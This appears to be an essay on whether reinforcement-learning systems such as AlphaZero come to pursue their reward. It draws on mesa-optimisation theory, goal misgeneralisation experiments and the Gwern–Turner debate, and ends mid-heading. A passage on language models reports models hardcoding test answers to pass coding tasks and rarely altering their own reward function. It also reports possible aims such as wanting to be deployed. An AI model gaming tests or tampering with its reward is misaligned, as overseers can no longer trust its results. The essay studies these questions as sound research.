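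Some of T82's errors look like bets of this kind. In one forgotten puzzle, a rook sacrifice wins, but T82 ranks two other rook moves above it. Stockfish evaluates both as almost exactly even, so T82 misses the win but does not end up in a losing position.

This explanation doesn't work for the mate that starts on f1, because caution could save almost nothing there. After T82's preferred queen retreat, its value head gives a 0.3% chance of winning and a 0.7% chance of drawing, so q is about 0.0065. Even a 1% chance of success would justify the queen capture. The network would need another forward pass to evaluate the retreat, but the pass that produces the policy also produces a value estimate for the original position, which gives a 96% chance of losing.

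Across all forgotten puzzles, T82 puts an average of 28.3% of its probability on moves that keep the game about level by Stockfish's evaluation, and 27.0% on moves that clearly lose. So its preference for safety sometimes saves a draw and sometimes loses the game.

The policy is trained to predict which moves a search would visit, so it may be a mistake to read its preferences as estimates of which move is most likely to win. In ordinary positions, a quiet move is often a good prediction, and a queen sacrifice usually isn't. The policy can therefore favor a move that is a sensible prediction of the search but a poor way to win from a particular position.

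This is close to the value-free repetition that Miller and colleagues call habit, since the policy copies the search's usual choices in positions where the search would choose differently. But these experiments don't show that it is a habit by the devaluation test, because none of them changed whether winning was wanted. Sorting the forgotten puzzles by how good the best quiet move is would test the betting explanation more directly. If the late shift towards safety weakens when every quiet move loses, the preference takes some account of what is at stake, but if the shift stays just as strong, the preference looks more like a habit.

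## Does training on a fixed reward make that reward the goal?

T82's preference for safe moves shows that training can give a network tendencies nobody intended. Many people still expect that a system trained for long enough on one fixed reward will come to pursue that reward, because training keeps whatever earns reward and discards the rest.

### The argument from selection

Written out in steps, the argument is:

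1. Training changes a system in whatever way raises its reward.
2. After enough training, the system's behaviour earns nearly as much reward as possible.
3. A system that earns nearly as much reward as possible, in many different situations, must be aiming at reward.
4. So a well-trained system aims at reward.

The first step fits AlphaZero only loosely, because its policy network learns to copy the search and the result of the game affects it indirectly. AlphaZero's superhuman play supports the second step, at least when AlphaZero uses its search. Most of the dispute is about the third step, which infers what a system is trying to achieve from what it does achieve. That inference fails for the lookup table for noughts and crosses, which gets perfect results without trying to do anything.

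*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. People designed bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap isn't trying to keep anything in. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This depends on how the system works internally, so good results can't show that a system is an optimiser. Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an informal introduction to the same ideas, uses "reward" for what training selects for and "utility" for what the trained system pursues.

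Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives:

- The base objective is the standard that training uses to choose between versions of the system.
- The mesa-objective is the standard that the trained system itself uses to choose between its options, if it does so at all.
- The behavioural objective is whatever an observer would infer from watching the system.

The base objective of AlphaZero's policy network is to match the search's visit counts, which is slightly different from winning. The network may have no mesa-objective. It would still have a behavioural objective, but so does a bottle cap, because any object perfectly achieves the objective of behaving as it does.

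In an example from the same paper, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent would earn full reward whether it learned to go to doors or to red things. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show which it had learned.

### Turner's reply

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the third step in 2022, arguing that trained systems do not optimise for reward. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose people train a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but nothing in its training so far has made pressing the button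 one of its goals. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A robot of this kind would press its reward button and leave the rubbish on the floor. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without searching or explicitly representing reward.

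Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects exactly as much as getting reward. Selection alone therefore doesn't determine which of these the agent will pursue; that depends on what the network learns most easily.

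Another defence of the selection argument relies on mathematical proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume an agent that tries everything, which a real agent couldn't survive. A chess program can safely lose millions of games, but it still sees only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Even where the proofs apply, they are about how much reward the behaviour earns and don't establish what the agent is aiming at.

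Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust a network directly according to the rewards its actions earn, as the second stage of the original AlphaGo's training did. It applies well to AlphaZero's policy network, which never receives the game result as a target, but less well to the value network. That network learns to predict the reward from the start, whereas Turner's robot had no computations about reward for training to strengthen. Turner doubts that adding a search changes the conclusion, but the essayist Gwern disagrees. Their dispute prompted the forum post *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, which asks for proofs or experiments on which algorithms pursue their reward.

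### The comparison with evolution

Evolution is Turner's main counterexample to the idea that selecting for something produces creatures that pursue it. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly and through relatives, but humans mostly want other things. Hubinger and colleagues add that plants don't seem to be trying to achieve anything, and that people often pursue aims that do badly by evolution's standard, for example when they decide not to have children.

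Evolution may have produced these other wants because they were easier to learn from. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) points out that a difficult objective usually comes with many simpler ones that give more frequent feedback. Someone who wants rich food finds out several times a day whether they got it, but it takes decades to find out how many descendants they will have. An agent with limited experience can even earn more of the true reward by training on a good substitute.

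The comparison with evolution is enough to refute the claim that selecting for X always produces something that pursues X. Hubinger and colleagues don't claim much more for it, and warn that it won't stand up to intense scrutiny. The forum post *Two Notions of a Goal* objects that people are born with very few aims and learn most of them from feedback during their lives, so a person's own learning may be a better model of training than evolution.

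AlphaZero also differs from our ancestors in ways that weaken the comparison with evolution. It has a network that estimates the reward in every position, while no early human had an estimate of their own genetic fitness. Contraception separated sex from reproduction after evolution had shaped people's desires, but nothing similar happens to AlphaZero as long as it plays by the rules it trained on.

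### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and three colleagues, argued that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar case in 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. A simple goal in a complex environment can require many different skills, so training on one reward may produce all of them. AlphaZero, for example, learned openings, sacrifices and endgames with only wins, draws and losses as its reward.

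This claim is compatible with Turner's, because it is about the abilities that training gives a system, not its goals. In one sense reward is obviously the target, since the training process, including the people who design it, selects for reward. Researchers keep the algorithms that produce higher-scoring systems, and AlphaGo Zero automated part of this by keeping a new network only if it clearly beat the best one so far. But this selection doesn't settle what the finished network aims at.

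This difference matters for how future systems are controlled. Silver and Sutton suggest using a reward that adapts to what the user wants. If a user asks to become fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback could correct it over time. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this could fail in two ways. The system might pursue the reward by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a machine that shakes it. It might also pursue something other than the reward, which the designers may not have foreseen.

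The second kind of failure arises because these systems judge a plan with a learned value function, which the true reward corrects only after they have carried out the plan. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they have learned to regard addiction as bad, even though the drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system. Some people with an alcohol problem take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which brings the reward into line with their values.

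Byrnes is discussing systems that are more like MuZero than like language models, so the point applies quite directly to the AlphaZero family. If AlphaZero's learned estimate v overrates some type of position, the search will steer towards such positions, and after training no reward arrives to correct the error. The drug example shows that a learned value can outweigh a reward the person fully understands. It doesn't show how often this happens, and human values have sources that AlphaZero lacks, such as advice from other people.

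### Experiments that separate the reward from its companions

Langosco and colleagues tested what agents learn when something else always goes along with the reward. They trained agents on simple video games, using 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps, and then changed the levels so that the two no longer always went together.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
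|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

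In the last game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and half the keys in the test were useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new levels but uses them for something other than the reward. In CoinRun it still avoided monsters and jumped over obstacles on its way to the wrong place. The yellow gem is a less clear case, because nothing in training favoured the line's shape over its colour.

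These agents had two parts much like AlphaZero's policy and value networks, and in CoinRun the two parts learned different things. The value estimate was highest at the wall where the coin usually lay, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. The researchers then let the agent pass through that wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right each time, away from where its value estimate was highest. The value part had learned something like "reach the wall" and the policy part something like "move right", and neither had learned "get the coin".

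AlphaZero's policy and value heads also learn from different targets, so they could diverge in a similar way, as they may have in T82's forgotten puzzles.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. It compares two explanations of a path τ through a level:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

In the first line, R runs over possible goals, and η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. In the second, d runs over sets of fixed reactions to what is directly in front of the agent. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the first probability is higher than the second on average. The researchers tested this on scripted paths in a simple grid. They calculated a 99.99% probability that a direct path to the wrong square came from a goal-seeking agent, compared with about 7% for a path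 that wandered until it hit a memorised route.

The test's result depends on which alternatives it includes. A table listing a move for every square could have produced the same direct path, but the comparison didn't include such tables among its fixed reactions. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

### Replications and corrections

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that bears more directly on whether agents pursue reward. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, earning points for each correct visit and losing them for each wrong one. In training, a guide that visited the spheres in the correct order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this guide with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new guide too, and did worse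 than it would have by moving at random. Its input included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop following. An agent that pursued reward for its own sake, and could use that information, would have tried another order.

In another of their experiments, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields gave no points but protected it. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting them after the monsters were gone, so it gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

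Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the CoinRun training and reports that a second agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train, without reward information, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. So the same rewarded levels can lead to something other than the original failure.

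The claim that the maze agent goes to the corner is too simple. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco's networks that had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted it more, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there, so visual closeness seems to trigger the pursuit of cheese.

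The network also has something like an internal target. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track the location of the cheese. When the team replaced the activations in those channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

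Mini and colleagues describe this as several goals, each active in different circumstances. But the behaviour also fits psychologists' description of a habit as a response triggered by a situation. Here the response is to navigate skilfully to a particular place. The agent can adapt its route, though the experiments don't show that it would stop going to the cheese if cheese became worthless.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied 108 agents to find out how training history affects these preferences. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape in small mazes, and most then had a second stage of training with another object. The team tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and gave every object a score so that

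P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs, using a rescaled Elo formula, predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although the reward had never required them to choose between two such objects.

Those preferences depended on earlier rewards as well as the latest one. The agent was still attracted to features of the first object after the second stage, and when the two objects shared a feature, it learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so we can't assume that agents always learn the same substitute.

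AlphaZero's reward stays the same throughout training, but some related systems are trained in more than one way. For example, Miłosz and colleagues gave BT4 extra self-play training, which mostly reordered moves it already ranked highly. This fits the idea that earlier preferences persist.

### Why ordinary chess and Go can't settle it

Goal misgeneralisation becomes less likely when training includes levels where pursuing the reward and pursuing a substitute require different behaviour. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share of such levels needed varied across three grid games. In two of them, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the substitute until the share reached about 10%. In the third,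 1% was enough.

They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every best policy for the substitute goal is also a best policy for the true one:

argmax V_substitute(π) ⊆ argmax V_true(π)

Here V is policy π's expected score in that level. If the cheese is in the corner, going to the corner is the same as going to the cheese, so training doesn't favor either goal.

In every position of ordinary chess, the goals "win the game" and "receive the reward" give every policy the same score, because AlphaZero gets +1 exactly when it wins. Training against a stronger opponent doesn't separate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training against an adversary that picks the levels that best distinguish between goals can prevent misgeneralisation, but ordinary chess has no levels that distinguish between these two. To apply Turner's definition, researchers would need to offer the program a choice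 such as a button that records a win without the program winning, and no legal chess move does that. Go comes slightly closer to separating the two goals, because the formal scoring used in training can differ from what human players would call a win.

Self-play gives training many chances to correct a crude substitute for winning, such as collecting pieces. A program with that goal would refuse sound sacrifices and lose games it could have won. AlphaZero's strong play is therefore good evidence that it doesn't simply pursue material.

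A substitute goal can survive training if it rarely fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and consider training that stops within some small distance ε of the best possible average. If the two goals call for different behavior in no more than a fraction ε of levels, an agent can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as well trained. For instance, if excessive caution matters in one training game in a thousand, it lowers the average score by at most 0.001. Training may never remove such a small fault, but it could be serious in a set of puzzles chosen because they require a sacrifice. T82's errors fit this pattern, although nobody has measured how often such positions came up in its training.

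### Language models

In 2025, Turner considered reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen their existing computations about reward. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning alone to produce reward optimisation. Models often cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into their code, but Turner argues that this shows only that they find unintended ways to pass, since a model can do it without caring about reward. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of trials. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might instead want each of its actions reinforced, or want to be deployed whatever its reward. It calls these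 aims plausible because, like reward-seeking, each is a simple goal that works well across training.

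## Does search make the whole system an optimiser of its reward?

AlphaZero's search uses the true result when a line of play reaches the end of the game, so the whole system might pursue the reward even if the network alone doesn't. Gwern Branwen and Alex Turner have argued about this in online exchanges.

Gwern argues that AlphaZero optimises its reward because tree search does. Given enough time, the search would expand the whole game tree and score every ending by the rules, so errors in the network's estimates would not affect the result. The network only speeds this up. Gwern compares it to a cache, a store of earlier results that saves a program from repeating a calculation. Adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. Even if the network has learned that capturing pieces is usually good, the search will still reject a capture once it finds that the move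 loses.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns training without planning, but Turner thinks its conclusion also holds for AlphaZero. On this view, AlphaZero learns an evaluator from past rewards and then searches with that evaluator, so the system may pursue anything that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner agrees that a search would optimise the reward if most of its optimisation came from comparing true rewards, but thinks most of AlphaZero's comes from the evaluator. As evidence, Turner points out that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its search.

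That evidence is weaker than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 Elo points without search. But this drop doesn't measure the influence of true rewards, because the search mostly compares the network's own estimates.

### What each argument assumes

| | Premise | Needed by | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With enough simulations, the search follows every line to the end of the game | Gwern | Mathematical; true if no prior is exactly zero |
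| 2 | Its values then converge on the true ones, however bad the network's estimates were | Gwern | Theorem for close relatives of AlphaZero's search |
| 3 | Real searches, with training that corrects the network, come close to this limit | Gwern | Empirical |
| 4 | A procedure optimises whatever it converges on | Gwern | Definition |
| 5 | Real searches mostly stop at unfinished positions and rely on v | Turner | Empirical |
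| 6 | v may have learned something that only went along with the reward | Turner | Empirical |
| 7 | v contributes more to the choice of move than true results do | Turner | Empirical |
| 8 | A system optimises the reward only if most of its optimising compares true rewards | Turner | Definition |

The theorems don't contradict anything Turner assumes, because they concern searches without a time limit. Much of the disagreement comes from the two definitions. Suppose v overrates bishops, and AlphaZero turns down a winning exchange to keep one. By Gwern's definition, a system that optimises the reward has made a mistake, which more search or training would correct. By Turner's definition, the system was optimising something else when it chose that move. Another participant in the debate accurately described AlphaZero as optimising a combination of predicted and actual reward, but this description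 leaves open how much each part contributes.

Gwern also argues that the training method doesn't determine what a system optimises. Suppose a simple network with no input learns to choose the left of two levers because that one gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, the network keeps choosing left. Now suppose a network with a memory receives its recent rewards as input, and the reward often moves between the levers during training. When the reward moves again after training, this network chooses the wrong lever a few times, gets nothing and switches to the other, without any change to its weights. Gwern counts this network as optimising its reward. AlphaZero's network is more like the simple one, because it receives no rewards as input. If AlphaZero optimises its reward in this sense, it must do so through its search.

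### Does the search converge?

In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the first convergence proof for UCT, an earlier form of MCTS that has no policy network. They concluded that UCT finds the best move given unlimited search (Nguyen and Ramanujan, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, 2022). *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, 2019) reports that this proof was incomplete, and proves convergence for a version whose exploration bonus uses a power of the visit count instead of its logarithm, much as AlphaZero's does. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012) proves that another variant converges however poor the heuristic policy that guides it, which supports Gwern's claim that enough search overcomes the network's errors.

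AlphaZero's own selection rule did not come from this theory. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) calls it a heuristic that researchers justified in hindsight. Still, there is reason to expect the search to converge in a finite game like chess. If the search stopped trying a move after n visits, the move's exploration term, c · P · √N / (1 + n), would grow without limit as N grew. The search therefore keeps returning to every move whose prior isn't exactly zero. But visits to an inferior move grow only in proportion to √N, so their share of the total and their effect on the averages shrink towards zero.

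Convergence can be extremely slow. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* established this for UCT, and Orseau and Munos (2024) extended the result to AlphaZero's rule in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. They use a chain of D decisions, at each of which the player can stop and collect a reward or go on. Stopping at once pays 1 − 1/D, and each later stop pays 1/D less. Only a player who goes on all D times receives the full reward of 1. The rewards get worse all the way to the best one, so the search keeps going back to the early stops. If both choices always have a prior of 0.5, the number of simulations before the search first reaches the end is at least

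2^(2^k), where k = D − 1 − 2 · log₂(cD), rounded down

Here c is the exploration constant times the prior. For D = 20 and c = 2, k is 8 and the minimum is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, whereas trying every path in turn would take only about a million attempts. The paper gives a larger minimum for this case, apparently because it used natural logarithms.

Orseau and Munos designed this chain to mislead the search, and the equal priors mean the network gives the search no guidance. They also note that an algorithm can escape the bound by never visiting the same ending twice. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) adds that worst-case results of this kind don't explain why UCT succeeds in games such as Go with a limited number of simulations.

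More search can make play worse for a while. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which UCT chose worse moves as its searches got longer. They proved that this can happen when every wrong move loses, even if the search evaluates positions perfectly, but the proof requires an exploration constant far above anything a real program uses, about 6,200 for 800 simulations. In experiments, they found the effect under a wide range of conditions, though again in UCT, which has no learned priors to guide it. Wrong moves can be just as decisive in chess. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to a good move changed who was winning, according to Stockfish.

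### How long can a good move wait?

A worked example shows what slow convergence means for AlphaZero. Suppose c is 1.5 and the network favours a move with a prior of 0.9, which the search values at 0.2. Another move wins by force but has a prior of only 0.01, and moves that the search hasn't tried count as 0. If nearly all N simulations so far have gone to the favoured move, the scores are:

- Favoured move: 0.2 + 1.5 · 0.9 · √N / (1 + N), or about 0.2 + 1.35/√N
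- Winning move: 0 + 1.5 · 0.01 · √N / (1 + 0) = 0.015 · √N

The search first tries the winning move when the scores are equal. Multiplying both by √N and rearranging gives

0.015 · N − 0.2 · √N − 1.35 = 0

The solution is √N ≈ 18.3, so the search first visits the winning move after about 330 simulations. If the move's prior is 0.001 instead, 0.015 becomes 0.0015, √N is about 140, and the first visit comes after about 19,500 simulations.

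AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. With a prior of 0.01 on the winning move, the search would find the win with about 470 simulations left. If the network recognises the new position as winning, they all go to that move, which ends up with 58% of the visits. Training then raises the move's probability from 1% towards 58%. With a prior of 0.001, the move gets no visits and training pushes its probability further down. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) identifies this weakness in the search, which can improve the training target only for moves it has tried at least once. The random noise in AlphaZero's training sometimes leads the search to try a move it would otherwise miss, but only at the root of the tree.

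Finding a good move once may not be enough. In a match, AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so in the example the search would need about 670 simulations in total for the winning move to overtake the favourite. With 600, AlphaZero would find the win but still play the favourite. If the move is a sacrifice and the network first values the resulting position at −0.3, the search won't try it again until about simulation 4,800. KataGo reduces this problem in training by giving any root move that has been visited once at least √(2 · P · N) visits, which is four for a prior P of 0.01 and N = 800 simulations.

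Matches allow much longer searches. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a minute per move against Stockfish, and it searched about 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million per move. At that speed, even a root move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit within a quarter of a second. But a winning line may need several moves that the network considers unlikely. Suppose each has a prior of 0.01 while the favoured move has 0.9, the opponent's replies are forced, and the network values the line at 0 until the last of these moves has been played. The waiting times are then roughly as follows.

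| Unlikely moves in the winning line | Simulations before the search tries the last one | Time at 80,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 19 seconds |
| 3 | 12 billion | 42 hours |

A good value network usually gives some hint earlier, so the search rarely has to wait this long. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) says AlphaZero's rule makes the search miss tactical traps, and describes an alternative that gives low-prior moves more early visits. The alternative's overall rating was 508.9 ± 0.7, compared with 508.1 ± 1.1 for AlphaZero's rule. So the change made no clear difference to average strength, though it may matter a great deal in particular positions.

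### What the search optimises in practice

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* gives a more exact description of what the search does before it converges. It proves that the visit proportions approximately follow the set of probabilities y that maximises

Σ yₐ · Qₐ − λ · KL(P, y), where λ = c · √N / (A + N)

The first term is the search's current estimate of the average value of the moves. KL(P, y) measures how far y has moved from the network's priors, and A is the number of legal moves. The search balances estimated value against a penalty for departing from those priors. With 30 legal moves and c = 1.5, λ falls from about 0.05 after 800 simulations to about 0.0007 after 4.8 million, so the policy network has little influence on the choice at the root after a long search.

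It doesn't make the choice of move independent of the value network in the same way, because Q still consists mostly of that network's estimates, v, wherever lines stop before the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves in each position, 4.8 million simulations aren't enough to try every sequence of five moves, counting both players' turns. The search goes much deeper along selected lines, but from an opening position few of them reach the end of the game.

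Schrittwieser's team found that MuZero, whose search never uses a game's true result, matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. Superhuman play therefore doesn't require true rewards in the search, which supports Turner's view that the evaluator contributes most to the system's play.

Gwern answers that v comes from the reward, so training corrects its errors sooner or later. It often does, and search also corrects T82's choice in nearly all of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied. But correction isn't guaranteed. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with perfect play in two games with known solutions. One was Chomp, in which players take turns biting squares off a chocolate bar and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. The plain version remained far from perfect in both games. Adding another training target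 helped considerably, which suggests that the usual combination of search and self-play was limiting the program. Some of KataGo's losses also persist under deep search.

Gwern is right that a search with no time limit would choose moves by the true reward, whatever the network had learned. With a realistic amount of search, AlphaZero optimises a learned forecast of the reward, and true results replace the forecast as the search starts to reach the end of the game. The forecast is much closer to the reward than something like counting pieces, because training fits it directly to game results. In familiar positions, optimising the forecast may be no different in practice from optimising the reward, but where the forecast is wrong and the search can't reach the end of the game, the system follows the forecast.

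### Winning or winning by more

Gwern also cites these programs' well-known tendency to give up territory or pieces for a safer win when ahead, and to take big risks when behind. Both behaviours make sense if only the result counts. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than its margin.

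Maximising the chance of winning and maximising the average score can lead to different moves. Suppose one move is certain to win by half a point, while another has a 30% chance of winning by 40 points and a 70% chance of losing by 10. The risky move has the higher average score, at 12 − 7 = 5 points, but usually loses. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) gives this kind of case as a reason why a search that averages scores would play worse. It also describes how programs trained only to win play inferior moves when ahead and play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with a large advantage and the estimated chance of winning is little help in choosing a move.

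Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested the alternative in *Leela Zero Score* by training Leela Zero, an open version of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final score on a 9×9 Go board instead of the winner. They compared it with SAI, a similar program that learned from wins and losses. After the first 200,000 training games, the score-trained program stayed about 1,500 Elo points behind. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 5,600.

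A strong amateur, one of the paper's authors, beat the score-trained program 14–1. The program's only win came in one of the five games in which it searched 20,000 positions per move instead of 400. It did not sacrifice a few stones for a better overall result. In balanced positions, it repeatedly played for a higher score instead of a narrow win, and lost. Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that this overreaching may be a direct effect of training for score.

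The experiment is good evidence that the reward affects how the program plays. It is weaker evidence about style, because a program 1,500 points weaker might handle sacrifices badly for other reasons, and the team reports only one training run. The team also required each new network to beat the previous best in a match, as AlphaGo Zero's training did, so some selection for winning remained.

AlphaGo's play when behind doesn't always look like sensible risk-taking. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016), by the developer of the Go program SmartGo, discusses the game that AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol. Once behind, AlphaGo made threats that Lee could easily answer, including moves 87 and 161. These lost points or reduced its later chances. Kierulf suggests that this happened because the search averages results. Some simulations follow replies that ignore the threat, which a strong player would never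 choose, and the resulting wins raise the threat's average value. Kierulf inferred this from the moves, without access to AlphaGo's calculations. If the explanation is right, a longer search should reduce the problem, because a smaller share of the simulations would follow bad replies.

### Is it the reward or the evaluator?

AlphaGo's narrow wins fit both sides of the dispute. The search may follow a quiet line to the end and find that it wins, or the value network may have learned that such positions usually win. The search can often reach the result near the end of a game but not in the middle, so a preference for safety in the middle must come mostly from the value network, whose training target doesn't include the margin of victory. Pasqualini and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two explanations, because they changed both the network's target and what the search maximises.

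Removing the search is one way to separate them. If a player uses only the value network and looks one move ahead, its lookahead doesn't reach the result until the last move. If this player also gives up points to protect a lead, the value network is enough to explain the behaviour.

A better experiment would combine the score-trained value network with a search that counts finished games only as wins or losses, and then increase the number of simulations. Experimenters would first have to convert the network's scores to a scale comparable with wins and losses. As more simulated lines reach the end of the game, the program should start to accept narrow wins if true results determine its choice of move, but keep playing for points if the value network does. The reverse combination, a win-trained network with a search that counts points, would provide a check.

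*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) used a similar design to separate what a network learns from what its search adds. The study biased the search towards answering forced threats, and switched this bias on or off separately in training and in play. It tested 9×9 Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and 19×19 Go. Without search, networks trained with the bias answered 26.3% of the threats in Gomoku, compared with 13.8% for networks trained without it. In Go the figures were 33.8% and 0.6%. Switching the bias back on during play raised both to nearly 100%. The networks had learned part of the behaviour, but most of it still depended on the search.

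Early in a game, few of the lines searched reach a result, so a program with an evaluator trained on score would probably favour a bigger score over a safe win. It would probably begin to accept narrow wins only near the end.

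## What happens when the rules or the aim change?

A program trained to maximize points instead of wins has a different aim from the start. A better test is to change the aim after training and check whether the program's play changes at once. Psychologists test rats in a similar way by making a food reward unappealing after the rats have learned to work for it.

### A thought experiment: checkmate loses

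As a thought experiment, we could keep the weights of a trained AlphaZero-style chess network fixed and change only how the search scores finished games, so that a player who gives checkmate now loses.

Suppose White can give checkmate on the next move. The policy network gives that move a prior of 0.9. The value network rates the positions after White's other moves at about 0.9, because White is still winning by the old rules. The search tries the mating move and scores it −1. With c = 1.5, the move's score on the selection rule after n visits, near the end of an 800-simulation search, is

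−1 + 1.5 · 0.9 · √800 / (1 + n)

This falls to 0.9 when n is about 19. The other 780 or so simulations go to different moves, and the program plays one of those instead of the mate. The high probability that the policy network gives to mate wastes about 2% of the search.

Twenty moves earlier, hardly any simulated lines reach checkmate. The search relies on v, which still rates an attack on the enemy king as good, so the program would build up a mating attack and then stop short of checkmate. It would also capture pieces whenever it could, which is a serious mistake in the new game because it now has to make the opponent checkmate it to win. If it captures everything but the king, the best it can get is a draw, since a lone king can't give checkmate.

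Near the end of the game, then, the program passes the devaluation test, because its choices depend on what checkmate is worth now. Earlier in the game it fails, because it chooses between positions by what they used to be worth, though it still works out where its moves lead, which an animal acting from habit doesn't do. The system is therefore goal-directed only within the range of its search, which more simulations would extend. Experimenters could measure that range by recording how many moves before a possible mate the program starts to play differently than it does under the old rules.

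Neither the policy network alone nor MuZero would adapt at all without retraining, because neither uses the true result when it chooses a move.

A real program could play badly after such a change for several reasons. Its values might still reflect the old aim, or its priors might keep the search away from moves that are now good. The new game might also lead to positions unlike those in training, and the network would misjudge these whatever the aim was.

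### Hex with the aim reversed

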